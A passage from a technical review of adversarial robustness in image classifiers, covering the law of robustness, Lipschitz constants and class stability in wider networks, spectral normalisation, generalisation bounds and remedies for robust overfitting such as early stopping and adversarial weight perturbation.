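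For ImageNet, which they counted as about 14 million photographs, they estimated that robust models need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robustly trained networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion, so they suggested that good robust models might not exist yet because networks were too small. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed dimension, which they took to be in the thousands. They also cited an estimate of about 40, which would make nd, the number of photographs times the dimension, only 560 million. Existing networks already had that many parameters.

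### Distance to the decision boundary

The law bounds the steepest slope anywhere, which may be far from the slope at typical inputs. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit noise even when its average squared slope is exponentially small. Rescaling the scores also changes their slope. Von Berg and colleagues therefore replaced the Lipschitz constant with "class stability", S, the average distance from an input to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. This is the average input margin of the predicted class.

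In the argument, 1/S acts as a kind of Lipschitz constant. If an input is at least S/2 from the decision boundary, the answer can change from +1 to −1 only over a distance of at least S/2, so its slope between that input and any other is at most 2/(S/2) = 4/S. Isoperimetry limits how often inputs lie within S/2 of the boundary.

The resulting law covers a finite family of classifiers, with p now standing for the logarithm of the number of classifiers, and p at least n. Suppose that even the best member has a true error rate of R, and that some classifier's training error is at most R − e. Given enough examples and some mild conditions on the decision regions, that classifier has, with high probability,

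S < max{ (3K/e) × √(cp/(nd)), √((8c/d) × log(6K/e)) },

where K is an unspecified constant. When p is close to n, both terms are proportional to 1/√d, which is about 0.018 for CIFAR-10 pictures scaled to length 1. Any classifier of that size that fits the training data this well must therefore be unstable. The first term reaches order 1 only when p is of order nd.

Isoperimetry limits S even when p is unlimited. The signed distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so it also clusters around its average. If a classifier gives each of two answers half the time, that average must be close to zero, and S can be at most about 4.2 × √(c/d). S can be much larger only if one answer dominates within each isoperimetric part of the data, for instance if each class forms its own part. Von Berg and colleagues mention that their framework extends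 to such mixtures.

Real networks have continuous weights, so they form infinite families, and class stability is no longer enough for the proof. For example, the scores 0.001 × tanh(x) and −0.001 × tanh(x) have almost the same weight but opposite signs at every x except zero. The theory therefore uses the ratio described earlier, the average margin divided by the Lipschitz constant. This ratio is never larger than S and obeys a similar law, with p as the number of parameters.

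### Stability in wider networks

To test the prediction, von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 units on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained each network until its training accuracy reached at least 99%. They estimated S by attacking test images at Euclidean radii from 0.01 to 2 and recording the smallest perturbation that changed the predicted class. If every attack failed, they recorded a distance of 2.

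On CIFAR-10, S rose with width for both depths and then began to level off. The narrowest eight-layer network is missing because it had not reached 99% training accuracy after 400 passes through the data. Convolutional networks showed the same trend. The widest fully connected network has about 36 million weights, less than a quarter of nd, so S rose in networks well below the size at which the law would permit a large S.

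The results on MNIST were less regular. S rose steadily with width in four-layer networks, but in eight-layer networks it fell at first. The narrow networks needed up to seven passes to reach 99% and the widest needed two, and longer training tends to enlarge the margins. When every network trained for seven passes, S rose across the whole range. It also rose among the widest networks when von Berg and colleagues extended the range of widths to 16,384 units. A network that wide has about 1.9 billion weights, around forty times nd for MNIST.

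Von Berg and colleagues describe their estimates as conservative lower bounds because of the cap at 2, but the estimates could err in either direction. The cap lowers the average, while an attack can miss a closer point on the boundary, which raises it.

They also trained networks on artificial Gaussian data with increasing variance. When the data were concentrated, S rose with width and then levelled off, as it did on the images, but when the variance was large, S fell in the widest networks. Extra width evidently does not help on every distribution, though the experiment was small.

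### Lipschitz constants in wider networks

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, estimated the Lipschitz constant itself by bounding it from both sides, since computing it exactly is impractical. The product of the layers' spectral norms gives an upper bound, and the steepest slope at any training input gives a lower bound.

The lower bound seems much closer to the true Lipschitz constant. In a two-dimensional example with 45 training points, the bounds were 136 and 389, and a search over a million points found a maximum slope of 144. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the bounds differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. Khromov and Singh took the 1,000 images where a smaller ResNet-18 was steepest and averaged them in pairs, but the slopes at the averaged images were less than twice as large. The search covered only a small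 part of the input space, so steeper places may exist.

In their main experiment, they trained convolutional networks of varying width, with about 10,000 to 1.4 million parameters, on the 50,000 pictures of CIFAR-100, grouped into 20 classes. Both bounds rose with width until the number of parameters was close to the number of training pictures, at around 50,000, and then fell. The test loss followed a similar curve. Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, found the same peak in the upper bound for convolutional and residual networks.

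This pattern is consistent with the law. Networks with far fewer than n parameters cannot fit the training set, so the law does not apply to them and their slopes can stay small. Near p = n, a network can only just fit the data, and the minimum slope is at its highest. It then falls as 1/√p, or by a factor of about five between 50,000 and 1.4 million parameters. Even the largest of these networks has less than 1% of nd parameters, but because the trade-off is gradual, wider networks can become smoother long before they reach nd.

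Part of the fall might reflect smaller scores, since cross-entropy does not fix their scale. But Khromov and Singh saw similar curves with the squared loss, where the labels set the scale.

They also shuffled between 0% and 100% of the labels in CIFAR-10. At a given width, the slope first rose with the share of shuffled labels and then fell. They attribute the fall to the network no longer being able to memorise the noise. A network that does not fit the labels can predict almost the same thing for every input, and its slope is then close to zero. The widest networks fitted random labels more smoothly than narrower ones did, as we would expect from the law.

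### Large networks under attack

A large network is not guaranteed to be robust, because the law gives only a minimum for the Lipschitz constant, and a network's constant can be far above it. For example, we can add any number of units whose outgoing weights are zero. This increases p and lowers the minimum, but the network's scores stay the same, so the same attacks succeed.

Ordinary training also tends to make networks steeper. Khromov and Singh trained two networks on a small one-dimensional version of MNIST, one with 256 hidden units and the other with 65,536. During training, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant grew 63-fold in the narrow network and 40-fold in the wide one.

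Large networks remain easy to attack after standard training. For example, Yang and colleagues' naturally trained CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of zero. Von Berg and colleagues' attacks changed the answer on more than 90% of images at every model size, and most of the failed attacks were on the largest networks. However, these attacks could move an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 2, which is enough to defeat many networks trained for robustness as well.

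Whether extra parameters are enough for a smooth fit depends on the model and how it is trained. Von Berg and colleagues cite a proof by Bombari and co-workers that they are enough for one idealised kind of network training. The same work shows that extra parameters are not enough for random-feature models, in which only the last layer learns. In the MNIST experiments that Bubeck and Sellke discuss, larger networks became more robust, but they were trained adversarially, which encourages robustness.

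The lower bound on the Lipschitz constant applies only when the loss is below the noise level, so a small model can also avoid it by not fitting the noise. Bubeck and Sellke suggest stopping training once the loss reaches that level.

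## Spectral normalisation in adversarial training

A network with enough parameters can fit its training data smoothly, but ordinary training seldom finds such a fit. Limiting the spectral norm of every layer enforces smoothness by bounding the network's Lipschitz constant. In adversarial training, this limit might also narrow the robust generalisation gap, since a network that cannot greatly amplify small differences between inputs should have more trouble memorising its perturbed training images.

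### Penalties and hard limits

Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, added a penalty on large spectral norms to the training loss. Their aim was better clean accuracy. They suspected that networks do worse on new pictures when their outputs react strongly to small changes in those pictures. Their method minimises

average loss + (λ/2) × (σ(W₁)² + σ(W₂)² + …),

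where σ(W) is the spectral norm of the weight matrix W and λ is the weight of the penalty, 0.01 in their experiments.

Weight decay penalises the sum of a matrix's squared entries, which equals the sum of its squared singular values. It therefore shrinks the matrix in every direction, and Yoshida and Miyato worried that this would lose useful information about the input. Their penalty acts only on the direction the matrix stretches most.

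Yoshida and Miyato tested four combinations of network and dataset, with either 64 or 4,096 images per training update. With 4,096 images, the spectral penalty gave the best clean test accuracy in all four cases. For a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, it reached 69.7%, compared with 67.1% for weight decay and 63.9% for no penalty. With 64 images, weight decay gave slightly better accuracy in both CIFAR-100 tests. They wrote that their penalty gave the smallest generalisation gap on every dataset except STL-10, but in their table the DenseNet on CIFAR-100 with 64 images per update is another exception, with a gap of 9.5 percentage points for the spectral penalty and 8.0 for weight decay.

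Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, replaced the penalty with a hard limit. They pointed out that the Lipschitz bound is the product of the layers' norms, whereas the penalty is a sum. If an update pushes a layer's norm above the limit, their method scales the layer back. Used alone, the method gave about the same clean accuracy as other leading remedies for overfitting, and combining it with them improved accuracy further. The generalisation gap was very small under a tight limit and widened as they relaxed it.

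The usual form of spectral normalisation comes from work on image generation. In a generative adversarial network, a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. "Adversarial" here refers to the competition between the two networks, not to perturbed inputs. In 2018, Miyato and co-workers divided each of the discriminator's weight matrices by an estimate of its spectral norm, and the generated images improved.

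Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, applied the technique to adversarial training. Related methods had already made ordinarily trained networks more robust. One was the Parseval network of Cissé and co-workers (2017), which constrains the singular values of the weight matrices. Farnia and colleagues replaced each weight matrix W with

W / max(1, σ(W)/β),

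where β is the chosen limit. A matrix whose norm is already below β stays as it is. Miyato and co-workers had instead rescaled every matrix to a fixed norm, which Farnia and colleagues found slower to train for classification.

### Power iteration

All these methods need the spectral norm at every training update, and computing it exactly each time would be too slow. They estimate it by power iteration:

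1. Choose a random vector u of length 1.
2. Compute Wu and rescale it to length 1. Call the result v.
3. Compute Wᵀv, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged, and rescale it to length 1. The result is the new u.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. The length of Wu is the current estimate of the spectral norm.

Suppose W has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), and we start with u = (1, 0).

| Rounds completed | u | Wu | Estimate |
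|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (3, 4) | 5 |
| 1 | (0.781, 0.625) | (2.343, 6.247) | 6.672 |
| 2 | (0.716, 0.698) | (2.147, 6.355) | 6.708 |

The true value is √45, or 6.708 to three decimal places. The matrix stretches the direction (1, 1) by √45 and the perpendicular direction (1, −1) by √5. The starting vector is an equal mixture of the two. Each round multiplies the (1, 1) component by 45 and the unwanted (1, −1) component by 5, so the unwanted component shrinks by a factor of nine relative to the other.

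The estimate approaches the spectral norm from below, because multiplying a unit vector by W cannot make it longer than σ(W). A normalised layer may therefore slightly exceed its limit, and anyone who wants a certificate should run more rounds at the end. During training, Yoshida and Miyato, like Farnia and colleagues, ran one round per update, starting from the vector kept from the previous update, because the weights change little between updates.

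With β = 1.6, normalisation divides the matrix in the example by about 4.19, which lowers its singular values from 6.708 and 2.236 to 1.6 and 0.533. This also reduces the smaller value, which Yoshida and Miyato wanted to leave unchanged. With λ = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1, one update of their penalty would lower the larger value from 6.708 to 6.701 and not change the smaller one.

### The norm of a convolution

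Yoshida and Miyato estimated the norm of a convolution as the norm of a matrix containing the filter's weights, with one row for each output channel. Multiplying this matrix by one patch of the image gives the output at that position. But neighbouring patches overlap, so changing one pixel affects outputs at several positions, and the matrix's norm doesn't account for this.

For example, a 3 × 3 filter of ones, with one input channel and one output channel, reshapes to a single row of nine ones, which has norm 3. But if we apply the filter to a large, uniformly grey image, every output away from the edges is nine times the input value, so the convolution's true norm is about 9.

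This error is bounded. With a k × k filter, each pixel belongs to at most k² patches, so the squared lengths of all the patches add up to at most k² times the squared length of the image. The true norm is therefore at most k times the norm of the reshaped filter, and the filter of ones comes close to this limit.

Writing out the full matrix of a convolution is impractical. For a layer with 64 input and 64 output channels on a 32 × 32 picture, the matrix is 65,536 × 65,536 and has 4.3 billion entries, although the layer's 3 × 3 filters contain only 36,864 numbers. Power iteration avoids this problem because it uses only the products Wu and Wᵀv. Gouk and colleagues computed these with an ordinary convolution and a transposed convolution, as did Farnia and colleagues. These operations are available in standard software and automatically account for the padding at the edges and the step size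 of the filter. *Fast Approximate Spectral Normalization for Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) instead uses the Fourier transform, which splits a picture into waves. Apart from edge effects, a filter with one input and one output channel only rescales and shifts each wave, so its norm is the largest rescaling factor.

Farnia and colleagues measured the effect of the shortcut on an AlexNet with two convolutional layers, using β = 1.6. When they normalised by the norms of the reshaped filters, the true norms of the two layers were 7.72 and 7.45, so together the layers could stretch a difference by a factor of up to 57.5 instead of 2.56. After adversarial training, this network classified every perturbed training picture correctly but only 55% of the held-out validation pictures. With the correct norms, the figures were 92% and 60%. The comparison somewhat favours the correct method, because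 Farnia and colleagues had chosen β for that method and did not retune it for the shortcut.

### A generalisation bound under attack

Farnia and colleagues also derived a generalisation bound to explain why small spectral norms should help. It uses the adversarial margin loss, which is the share of inputs whose margin is γ or less after a particular attack. When γ is zero, the loss is the error rate under that attack, with ties counted as errors.

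The proof belongs to a family known as PAC-Bayes, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". These proofs start with a randomised network, whose weights are the trained weights plus random noise. They compare its distribution of weights with a "prior", a distribution chosen without looking at the training data. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples,

average test error ≤ average training error + 2√(2(KL + ln(2n/δ))/(n − 1)).

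KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of the noisy weights is from the prior. If both distributions are Gaussian with standard deviation τ in every weight, and the prior is centred at zero, KL is the squared length of the trained weight vector divided by 2τ². A network that tolerates more noise allows a larger τ, which makes this term smaller.

Extending this result to the trained network itself requires noise that is unlikely to change the scores by more than a fraction of the margin. Smaller spectral norms allow more noise and so give a tighter bound, as in Neyshabur and colleagues' proof for clean inputs.

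An attack complicates the proof because changing the weights also changes the perturbation. For instance, the fast gradient method moves the input a distance ε in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If the gradient of the loss is almost zero, a tiny change in the weights can reverse that direction. Farnia and colleagues therefore assumed that the gradient has length at least κ at and around every possible input. Leaving out a small term for the confidence level, they proved that, for a network with d layers of width h and inputs of length at most B,

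test error under attack ≤ adversarial margin loss on the training set + constant × √((B + ε)² d² h log(dh) Φ/(γ²n)).

The term Φ depends on the weights:

Φ = P² × (1 + (ε/κ) × P × Q)² × (sum of ‖Wᵢ‖_F²/σ(Wᵢ)²).

P is the product of all the spectral norms, and ‖W‖_F² is the sum of the squared entries of W. Q is the sum of the partial products σ(W₁), σ(W₁)σ(W₂) and so on up to P.

The attack's contribution is (ε/κ) × P × Q. In a five-layer network where each layer has spectral norm 2, P × Q is 32 × 62 = 1,984. The product falls to 5 if the norms are 1, and to about 0.03 if they are 0.5. Farnia and colleagues concluded that the attack's contribution vanishes when the norms are small enough.

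This overstates how quickly the attack's part vanishes, because κ cannot stay fixed while the norms shrink. Under their assumptions, the gradient of the loss is never longer than P, so κ is at most P and the attack's part is at least ε × Q. With norms of 0.5 and their CIFAR-10 radius of 2.44, that is at least 2.4. Smaller norms also make the scores smaller, so the margin γ has to shrink too.

In *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023) removed the assumption about κ. They compared the worst margins of two networks within the attack radius instead of tracking how the perturbation changes. Suppose network A's worst margin is 1, at the point x′, and network B's worst margin is 3. B's margin at x′ is then at least 3, so the two networks' margins differ by at least 2 there. Two networks with nearly the same margins at every point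 therefore also have nearly the same worst margins, however far apart their worst points are.

This argument extends the bound for clean inputs to adversarial inputs by replacing B with B + ε, without adding a term for the attack to Φ. The resulting bound covers the worst possible perturbation, not just one attack method. It also applies to ReLU networks, unlike the attack bounds of Farnia and colleagues. If ε is about 5% of B, as in their experiments, the attack raises the bound by about 5%.

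Xiao and colleagues concluded that the extra terms in earlier bounds were artefacts of the proofs and do not explain the large robust generalisation gap. They found that adversarial training produces weights with much higher spectral complexity, which they consider a likely cause of the gap. Their theory gives a reason to limit spectral norms during adversarial training, but their bounds are too loose to usefully limit the error. For VGG networks on CIFAR-10, the bounds exceed 10⁹, while an error rate cannot exceed 1.

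### Experiments with adversarial training

Farnia and colleagues tested 42 combinations of dataset, network and training method. They trained on clean images or against one of three attacks: the fast gradient method, a 15-step projected-gradient attack, or Wasserstein risk minimisation (WRM), which subtracts a penalty proportional to the squared length of the perturbation instead of fixing a radius. For each combination, they tried four to six values of β and kept the value that performed best on 500 validation images.

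The Euclidean radius was 5% of the average input norm, or 2.44 for CIFAR-10, which implies an average norm of about 49. If pixel values lay between 0 and 1, only an almost white image could have a norm that large, so the inputs must have been on another scale. The radius is therefore not comparable with those given earlier.

The table gives some of the results as percentages. Each accuracy is for images perturbed by the same kind of attack used in training, and the fixed-radius attacks use the Euclidean norm.

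| Dataset and network | Attack | Training accuracy, without → with normalisation | Test accuracy, without → with normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | None | 100 → 100 | 79 → 79 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | Fast gradient | 98 → 93 | 54 → 63 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | Projected gradient | 99 → 92 | 50 → 62 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | WRM | 100 → 76 | 61 → 65 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Projected gradient | 99 → 100 | 49 → 55 |
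| CIFAR-10, two hidden layers | Projected gradient | 93 → 66 | 35 → 48 |
| SVHN, AlexNet | Projected gradient | 100 → 85 | 78 → 81 |
| MNIST, two hidden layers | Projected gradient | 100 → 100 | 96 → 97 |

Farnia and colleagues report gains of 9, 11 and 4 percentage points for AlexNet on CIFAR-10. The table's figures for the projected-gradient attack differ by 12 points rather than 11, presumably because of rounding. Test accuracy rose in 31 of the 42 combinations and was unchanged to the nearest point in the other 11. Those 11 include three trained on clean images where having no limit gave the best results on the validation set.

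For AlexNet under the projected-gradient attack, the robust gap fell from 49 points to 30, mostly because test accuracy rose. Under WRM it fell from 39 points to 11, but only 4 of those 28 points came from better test accuracy, and the rest came from a worse fit to the training set. The ResNet still fitted every perturbed training image after normalisation and had a gap of 45 points, so the chosen limit evidently did not prevent memorisation in that network.

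Farnia and colleagues also trained AlexNet on random labels. Adversarial training alone only slightly delayed fitting them. With a suitable β, the network had difficulty fitting random labels but did as well as before, or better, on the true ones. Yang and colleagues' distances imply that a smooth function can fit random labels on CIFAR-10, so the difficulty must come from the architecture, the training or the particular limit.

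Spectral normalisation also did better than three common remedies for overfitting: dropout, weight decay and batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs using averages over a batch of pictures. For AlexNet under the projected-gradient attack, validation accuracy was 48% with no remedy, 52% with dropout, 54% with batch normalisation, 55% with weight decay and 60% with spectral normalisation. However, Farnia and colleagues tuned β but report only one setting each for dropout and weight decay. The networks in the main experiments used none of the three remedies, so the gains in the table are over an unusually weak baseline.

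Spectral normalisation made AlexNet more robust even without adversarial training, though adversarial training helped more and the combination helped most. Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into the attack, so normalisation lengthened AlexNet's training against the projected-gradient attack by only about 5%, compared with 24% for training on clean images.

### Small certificates from the product bound

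The gains above are in accuracy under attack, and the robustness guaranteed by the product of the layers' norms is much weaker than that accuracy suggests. For a network of five layers, each with spectral norm 1.6, the product is about 10.5. By the certificate formula, the leading score must then exceed every other by at least √2 × 10.5 × 2.44, or about 36, to guarantee that no perturbation within the radius of 2.44 changes the answer.

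Residual networks have looser bounds because each block adds its input to its output. Gouk and colleagues showed that a block's Lipschitz constant is at most 1 plus the product of the norms of its layers. For a block with two layers of norm 1.6, the bound is 1 + 1.6² = 3.56. Ten such blocks have a combined bound of about 327,000, even though every layer is within the limit.

We could choose a smaller β, but that can cause underfitting. In *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) trained a network with 500 hidden units on MNIST and penalised the product of its two layers' norms. A moderate penalty enlarged the radius within which they could certify the network's predictions. A stronger penalty reduced clean accuracy and eventually stopped enlarging the certified radius. The same happened on the training images, so poor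 generalisation was not the cause. Additional layers helped only slightly.

Much better certificates are possible on MNIST. Huster and colleagues calculated that 95% of its digits lie at a Euclidean distance of more than 4 from the nearest digit of another class. A construction similar to that of Yang and colleagues gives a function that certifies those digits up to a radius of about 2. Huster and colleagues acknowledged that this function would probably generalise badly, but argued that networks with penalised norms could not even fit the training set with a strong certificate.

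### Functions that the product bound excludes

Huster and colleagues traced part of the underfitting to the bound. The absolute value |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and a ReLU network can compute it with two hidden units, as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). For perturbations measured by ℓ∞ distance, the norm of a matrix is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. The first layer multiplies x by 1 and by −1 in separate rows, so its norm is 1. The last layer adds the two results in one row, so its norm is 2. The bound is the product of these norms, which is 2, twice the true constant.

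No choice of weights or additional layers can bring the product bound for |x| below 2. To prove this, Huster and colleagues added the sizes of all the changes in a function's slope along a line to the absolute values of its slopes at the two ends. ReLU never increases this total, and a linear layer increases it by at most a factor equal to the layer's norm, so a network with product bound k can reach at most 2k. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and has size 1 at each end, which gives a total of 4, so k must be at least 2.

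The product bound becomes looser with every turn. A zigzag with nine turns and slopes of 1 and −1 has a total of 9 × 2 + 2 = 20, so its product bound is at least 10, although its true constant is still 1. A certificate based on the product is therefore at least ten times smaller than one based on the true constant. Penalising the product during training also discourages the network from learning such a function, which could matter wherever classes alternate along a line through the data.

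Huster and colleagues also extended the limit to Euclidean distance by claiming that the spectral norm never exceeds the ℓ∞ norm, but a matrix with one column and two entries of 1 has an ℓ∞ norm of 1 and a spectral norm of √2. The bound in their example is still loose under Euclidean distance, since both layers have spectral norm √2 and the product is again 2.

Considering the two layers together gives a tighter bound than multiplying their norms. Once we know which ReLU units are active, the network is linear and its norm is easy to compute. For |x|, the slope is 1 or −1 with one active unit and 0 with both, so the largest norm is 1, which is the exact Lipschitz constant. The number of possible combinations of active units doubles with every hidden unit, so practical methods compute an upper bound on the maximum instead. When Huster and colleagues penalised this upper bound on MNIST, they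 obtained better certificates than with the product. The bound can still be loose because it includes combinations that no input produces.

*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) introduces LipLT, a Lipschitz bound for deeper networks that is provably tighter than the product of the layers' norms and can be included in the training loss. The method penalises the Lipschitz constant mainly in directions where the classifier is vulnerable. It becomes computationally demanding for very deep networks or many classes, and the bound is still global, so it can be conservative, as acknowledged in the paper.

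A network under a strict Lipschitz limit can still fit its training data. Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks for 3,000 epochs, and these fitted the CIFAR-10 training set with certificates well beyond the usual radius. Many 1-Lipschitz networks use exactly orthogonal layers, described in a later section, so that vectors don't shrink from one layer to the next.

### Smoothness near the data

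Limits on the layers apply to every possible input, including noise that no user would submit. The ideal classifier that Hein and Andriushchenko described changes steeply between classes, so a global limit may waste some of the network's capacity.

Yoshida and Miyato regarded their penalty's global reach as an advantage, because a limit on the weights also covers unseen inputs, while adversarial training perturbs only the training images. Yang and colleagues' construction is another reply to the concern that a global limit is too strict, since a function can satisfy such a limit and still make no errors when the classes are well separated.

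Other methods measure smoothness on the training data. *MaxGain* (2018) constrains an approximate Lipschitz constant computed on that data, which avoids restricting the network in irrelevant regions but gives no guarantee for new inputs. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) penalises departures from a linear approximation of the network near each training image. As the penalty weight rose from 0 to 0.7, the local Lipschitz constant, measured with the same ratio that Yang and colleagues used, generally fell. But the largest weights hurt performance, and the authors chose 0.5. Too much smoothing can evidently be harmful even when it applies only near the data.

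Later work also used stronger attacks than the 15-step attack of Farnia and colleagues. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) compares several penalties in a form of adversarial training that needs less computation, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. A new penalty motivated by the Lipschitz condition gave the best robust accuracy under every attack, including AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. One of the other penalties had 50.96% accuracy under a 50-step projected-gradient attack but only 46.56% under AutoAttack.

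The figures of Farnia and colleagues are probably too high for the same reason, and the benefit of normalisation could be larger or smaller under AutoAttack. The LAW experiments cannot settle this because their penalty acts on the loss near each image, not on the spectral norms. The 2021 work on fast approximate normalisation reports very low success rates for attacks on spectrally normalised networks with perturbations of limited size, but how convincing this is depends on the strength of the attacks.

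## Reducing overfitting in adversarial training

Adversarial training makes a network's scores change slowly around its training images, but much of the resulting robustness is lost on new images. Spectral normalisation narrows this gap by limiting how much each layer can amplify a change in its input. Many researchers have instead left the training loss unchanged and reduced overfitting with methods such as early stopping, weight averaging or training on more images. These methods do not bound the network's Lipschitz constant, so they provide no robustness certificate. The robust accuracies below are therefore all measured with attacks and are upper estimates.

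### The fall in robust accuracy

The clean test accuracy of ordinary networks usually holds steady or improves with further training, even after they fit the whole training set. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training does not follow this pattern.

"Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning" (Rice et al., 2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10 against a ten-step projected-gradient attack with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, was cut after 100 and 150 passes through the data. Shortly after the first cut, robust test accuracy jumped to 56.8%. It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. The paper called this robust overfitting and found it on other datasets too.

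| Dataset | Attack radius | Best robust test accuracy (%) | Final robust test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6 | 68.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 |

Robust accuracy begins to fall soon after the learning rate drops, so Rice and colleagues also tried lowering the rate more gradually. This smoothed the learning curves, but robust accuracy still fell, and its peak was lower than with a sudden cut. Wider networks reached higher peaks, although robust accuracy fell afterwards at every width. Extra training and extra parameters both make a model more complex, but only extra training caused a lasting drop in robust accuracy.

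### Early stopping and other remedies

Early stopping means keeping the weights from the point in training when robust accuracy on held-out images was highest. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images to measure this. The ResNet-18 they selected had a robust test accuracy of 53.1%, close to the 53.3% they would have got by selecting on the test set.

Much of the apparent progress since the first adversarial training methods depended on when training stopped. Zhang and colleagues reported about 56.6% robust accuracy for TRADES on CIFAR-10. When Rice and colleagues repeated the experiment, TRADES peaked at 55.9% and fell to 49.4% by the end of training. Plain adversarial training with early stopping reached 57.7% against a 20-step attack, using the same architecture.

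They then compared early stopping with other remedies for overfitting, using the ResNet-18 and the best setting they found for each remedy.

| Remedy | Best robust test accuracy (%) | Final robust test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 53.3 | 53.1 |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 51.4 | 47.0 |
| Penalty on squared weights | 53.6 | 44.8 |
| Cutout (blanking out a patch) | 53.3 | 51.2 |
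| MixUp (blending two images) | 53.7 | 50.9 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 59.8 | 52.9 |

Cutout, MixUp and the penalties were either too weak to stop the fall in robust accuracy or so strong that the network could no longer fit its training images well. Even combined with early stopping, they gained at most 0.4 points over early stopping alone. Unlabelled images helped much more. The final robust accuracy with them is low because it swung widely from one epoch to the next, so it still helps to choose a good moment to stop.

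Early stopping narrows the robust gap mainly by lowering training accuracy. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, trained a similar ResNet-18 for 200 passes and measured robust accuracies of 84% on training images and 43% on test images. Around the hundredth pass, the figures were about 60% and 53%. Stopping there shrinks the gap from 41 points to about 7, with about 24 points of the reduction coming from lower training accuracy and about 10 from higher test accuracy. Training for too long may also explain some of the gaps of 43 to 50 points that Yang and colleagues found on CIFAR-10.

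### Adversarial weight perturbation

Wu, Xia and Wang wanted to narrow the gap between robust training and test accuracy without stopping training halfway through. They measured how quickly the adversarial loss rises when the weights change slightly, generating new adversarial images for each set of weights. The loss was nearly flat around the current weights before robust test accuracy peaked, and became steeper as the gap widened. Across several training methods, those with flatter losses also had smaller gaps. Early stopping gave the flattest loss, but other methods had higher robust test accuracy because they fitted the training images better.

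Their method, adversarial weight perturbation, looks for weights w that minimise

max over v of the average over the training set of { max loss(F_{w+v}(x′), y) over all x′ within distance ε of x }.

The inner maximum finds the worst perturbation x′ for each image separately. The outer maximum finds a single change v to the weights that raises the average loss over all the images. In each layer, the norm of v may be at most γ times the norm of the weights, with γ around 0.005. The limit is relative because a ReLU network's output stays the same if we multiply one layer by 10 and divide the next by 10, so an absolute limit would mean little.

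Both maxima are approximate. Each training update works as follows:

1. Attack every image in the batch with ten gradient steps.
2. Move the weights one step in the direction that raises the average loss on the attacked images, staying within the limit.
3. Compute the gradient at the shifted weights and use it to update the network.
4. Undo the shift from step 2.

Suppose two settings of the weights both have an adversarial loss of 0.5, but the worst small change to the weights raises the loss to 0.6 for one and to 2 for the other. Ordinary adversarial training does not distinguish between them. Adversarial weight perturbation favours the first, but lengthens training by about 8%.

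On CIFAR-10, the final robust accuracy of the ResNet-18 rose from 44.4% to 54.7%, while its peak rose only from 52.8% to 55.4%. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) similarly attributes the gain mainly to suppressing robust overfitting, and finds that large weight perturbations lower even the best robust accuracy. For wide residual networks evaluated with AutoAttack, Wu, Xia and Wang raised the best robust accuracy from 52.60% to 54.04% with plain adversarial training and from 53.08% to 56.17% with TRADES. For a network also trained on unlabelled images, it rose only from 59.53% to 60.05%.

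Random weight perturbations worked far less well than adversarial ones. They needed about the same norm as the weights to flatten the loss as much as adversarial perturbations with γ = 0.005, and networks were hard to train with perturbations that large.

Wu, Xia and Wang justify their method with a PAC-Bayes bound on the generalisation gap. The bound depends on how much random noise in the weights raises the loss, but it also contains a KL divergence term. For a network with 10 million weights, noise with a total length of 0.5% of the weight vector's length makes this term about 2 × 10¹¹. A useful bound on CIFAR-10 needs the term to be well below 50,000, so the experiments are much better evidence for the method than the proof is.

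### Weight averaging with data augmentation

Another way to find flatter solutions is to average the weights over the course of training. After each update, training continues from the current weights w as usual, but a second copy w̄ changes to

a × w̄ + (1 − a) × w,

and this copy becomes the final network. With a = 0.995, a typical value, the weights from 200 updates ago count about 37% as much as the latest ones. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), averaging raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.41 points, or by 0.73 points when the network also had additional images.

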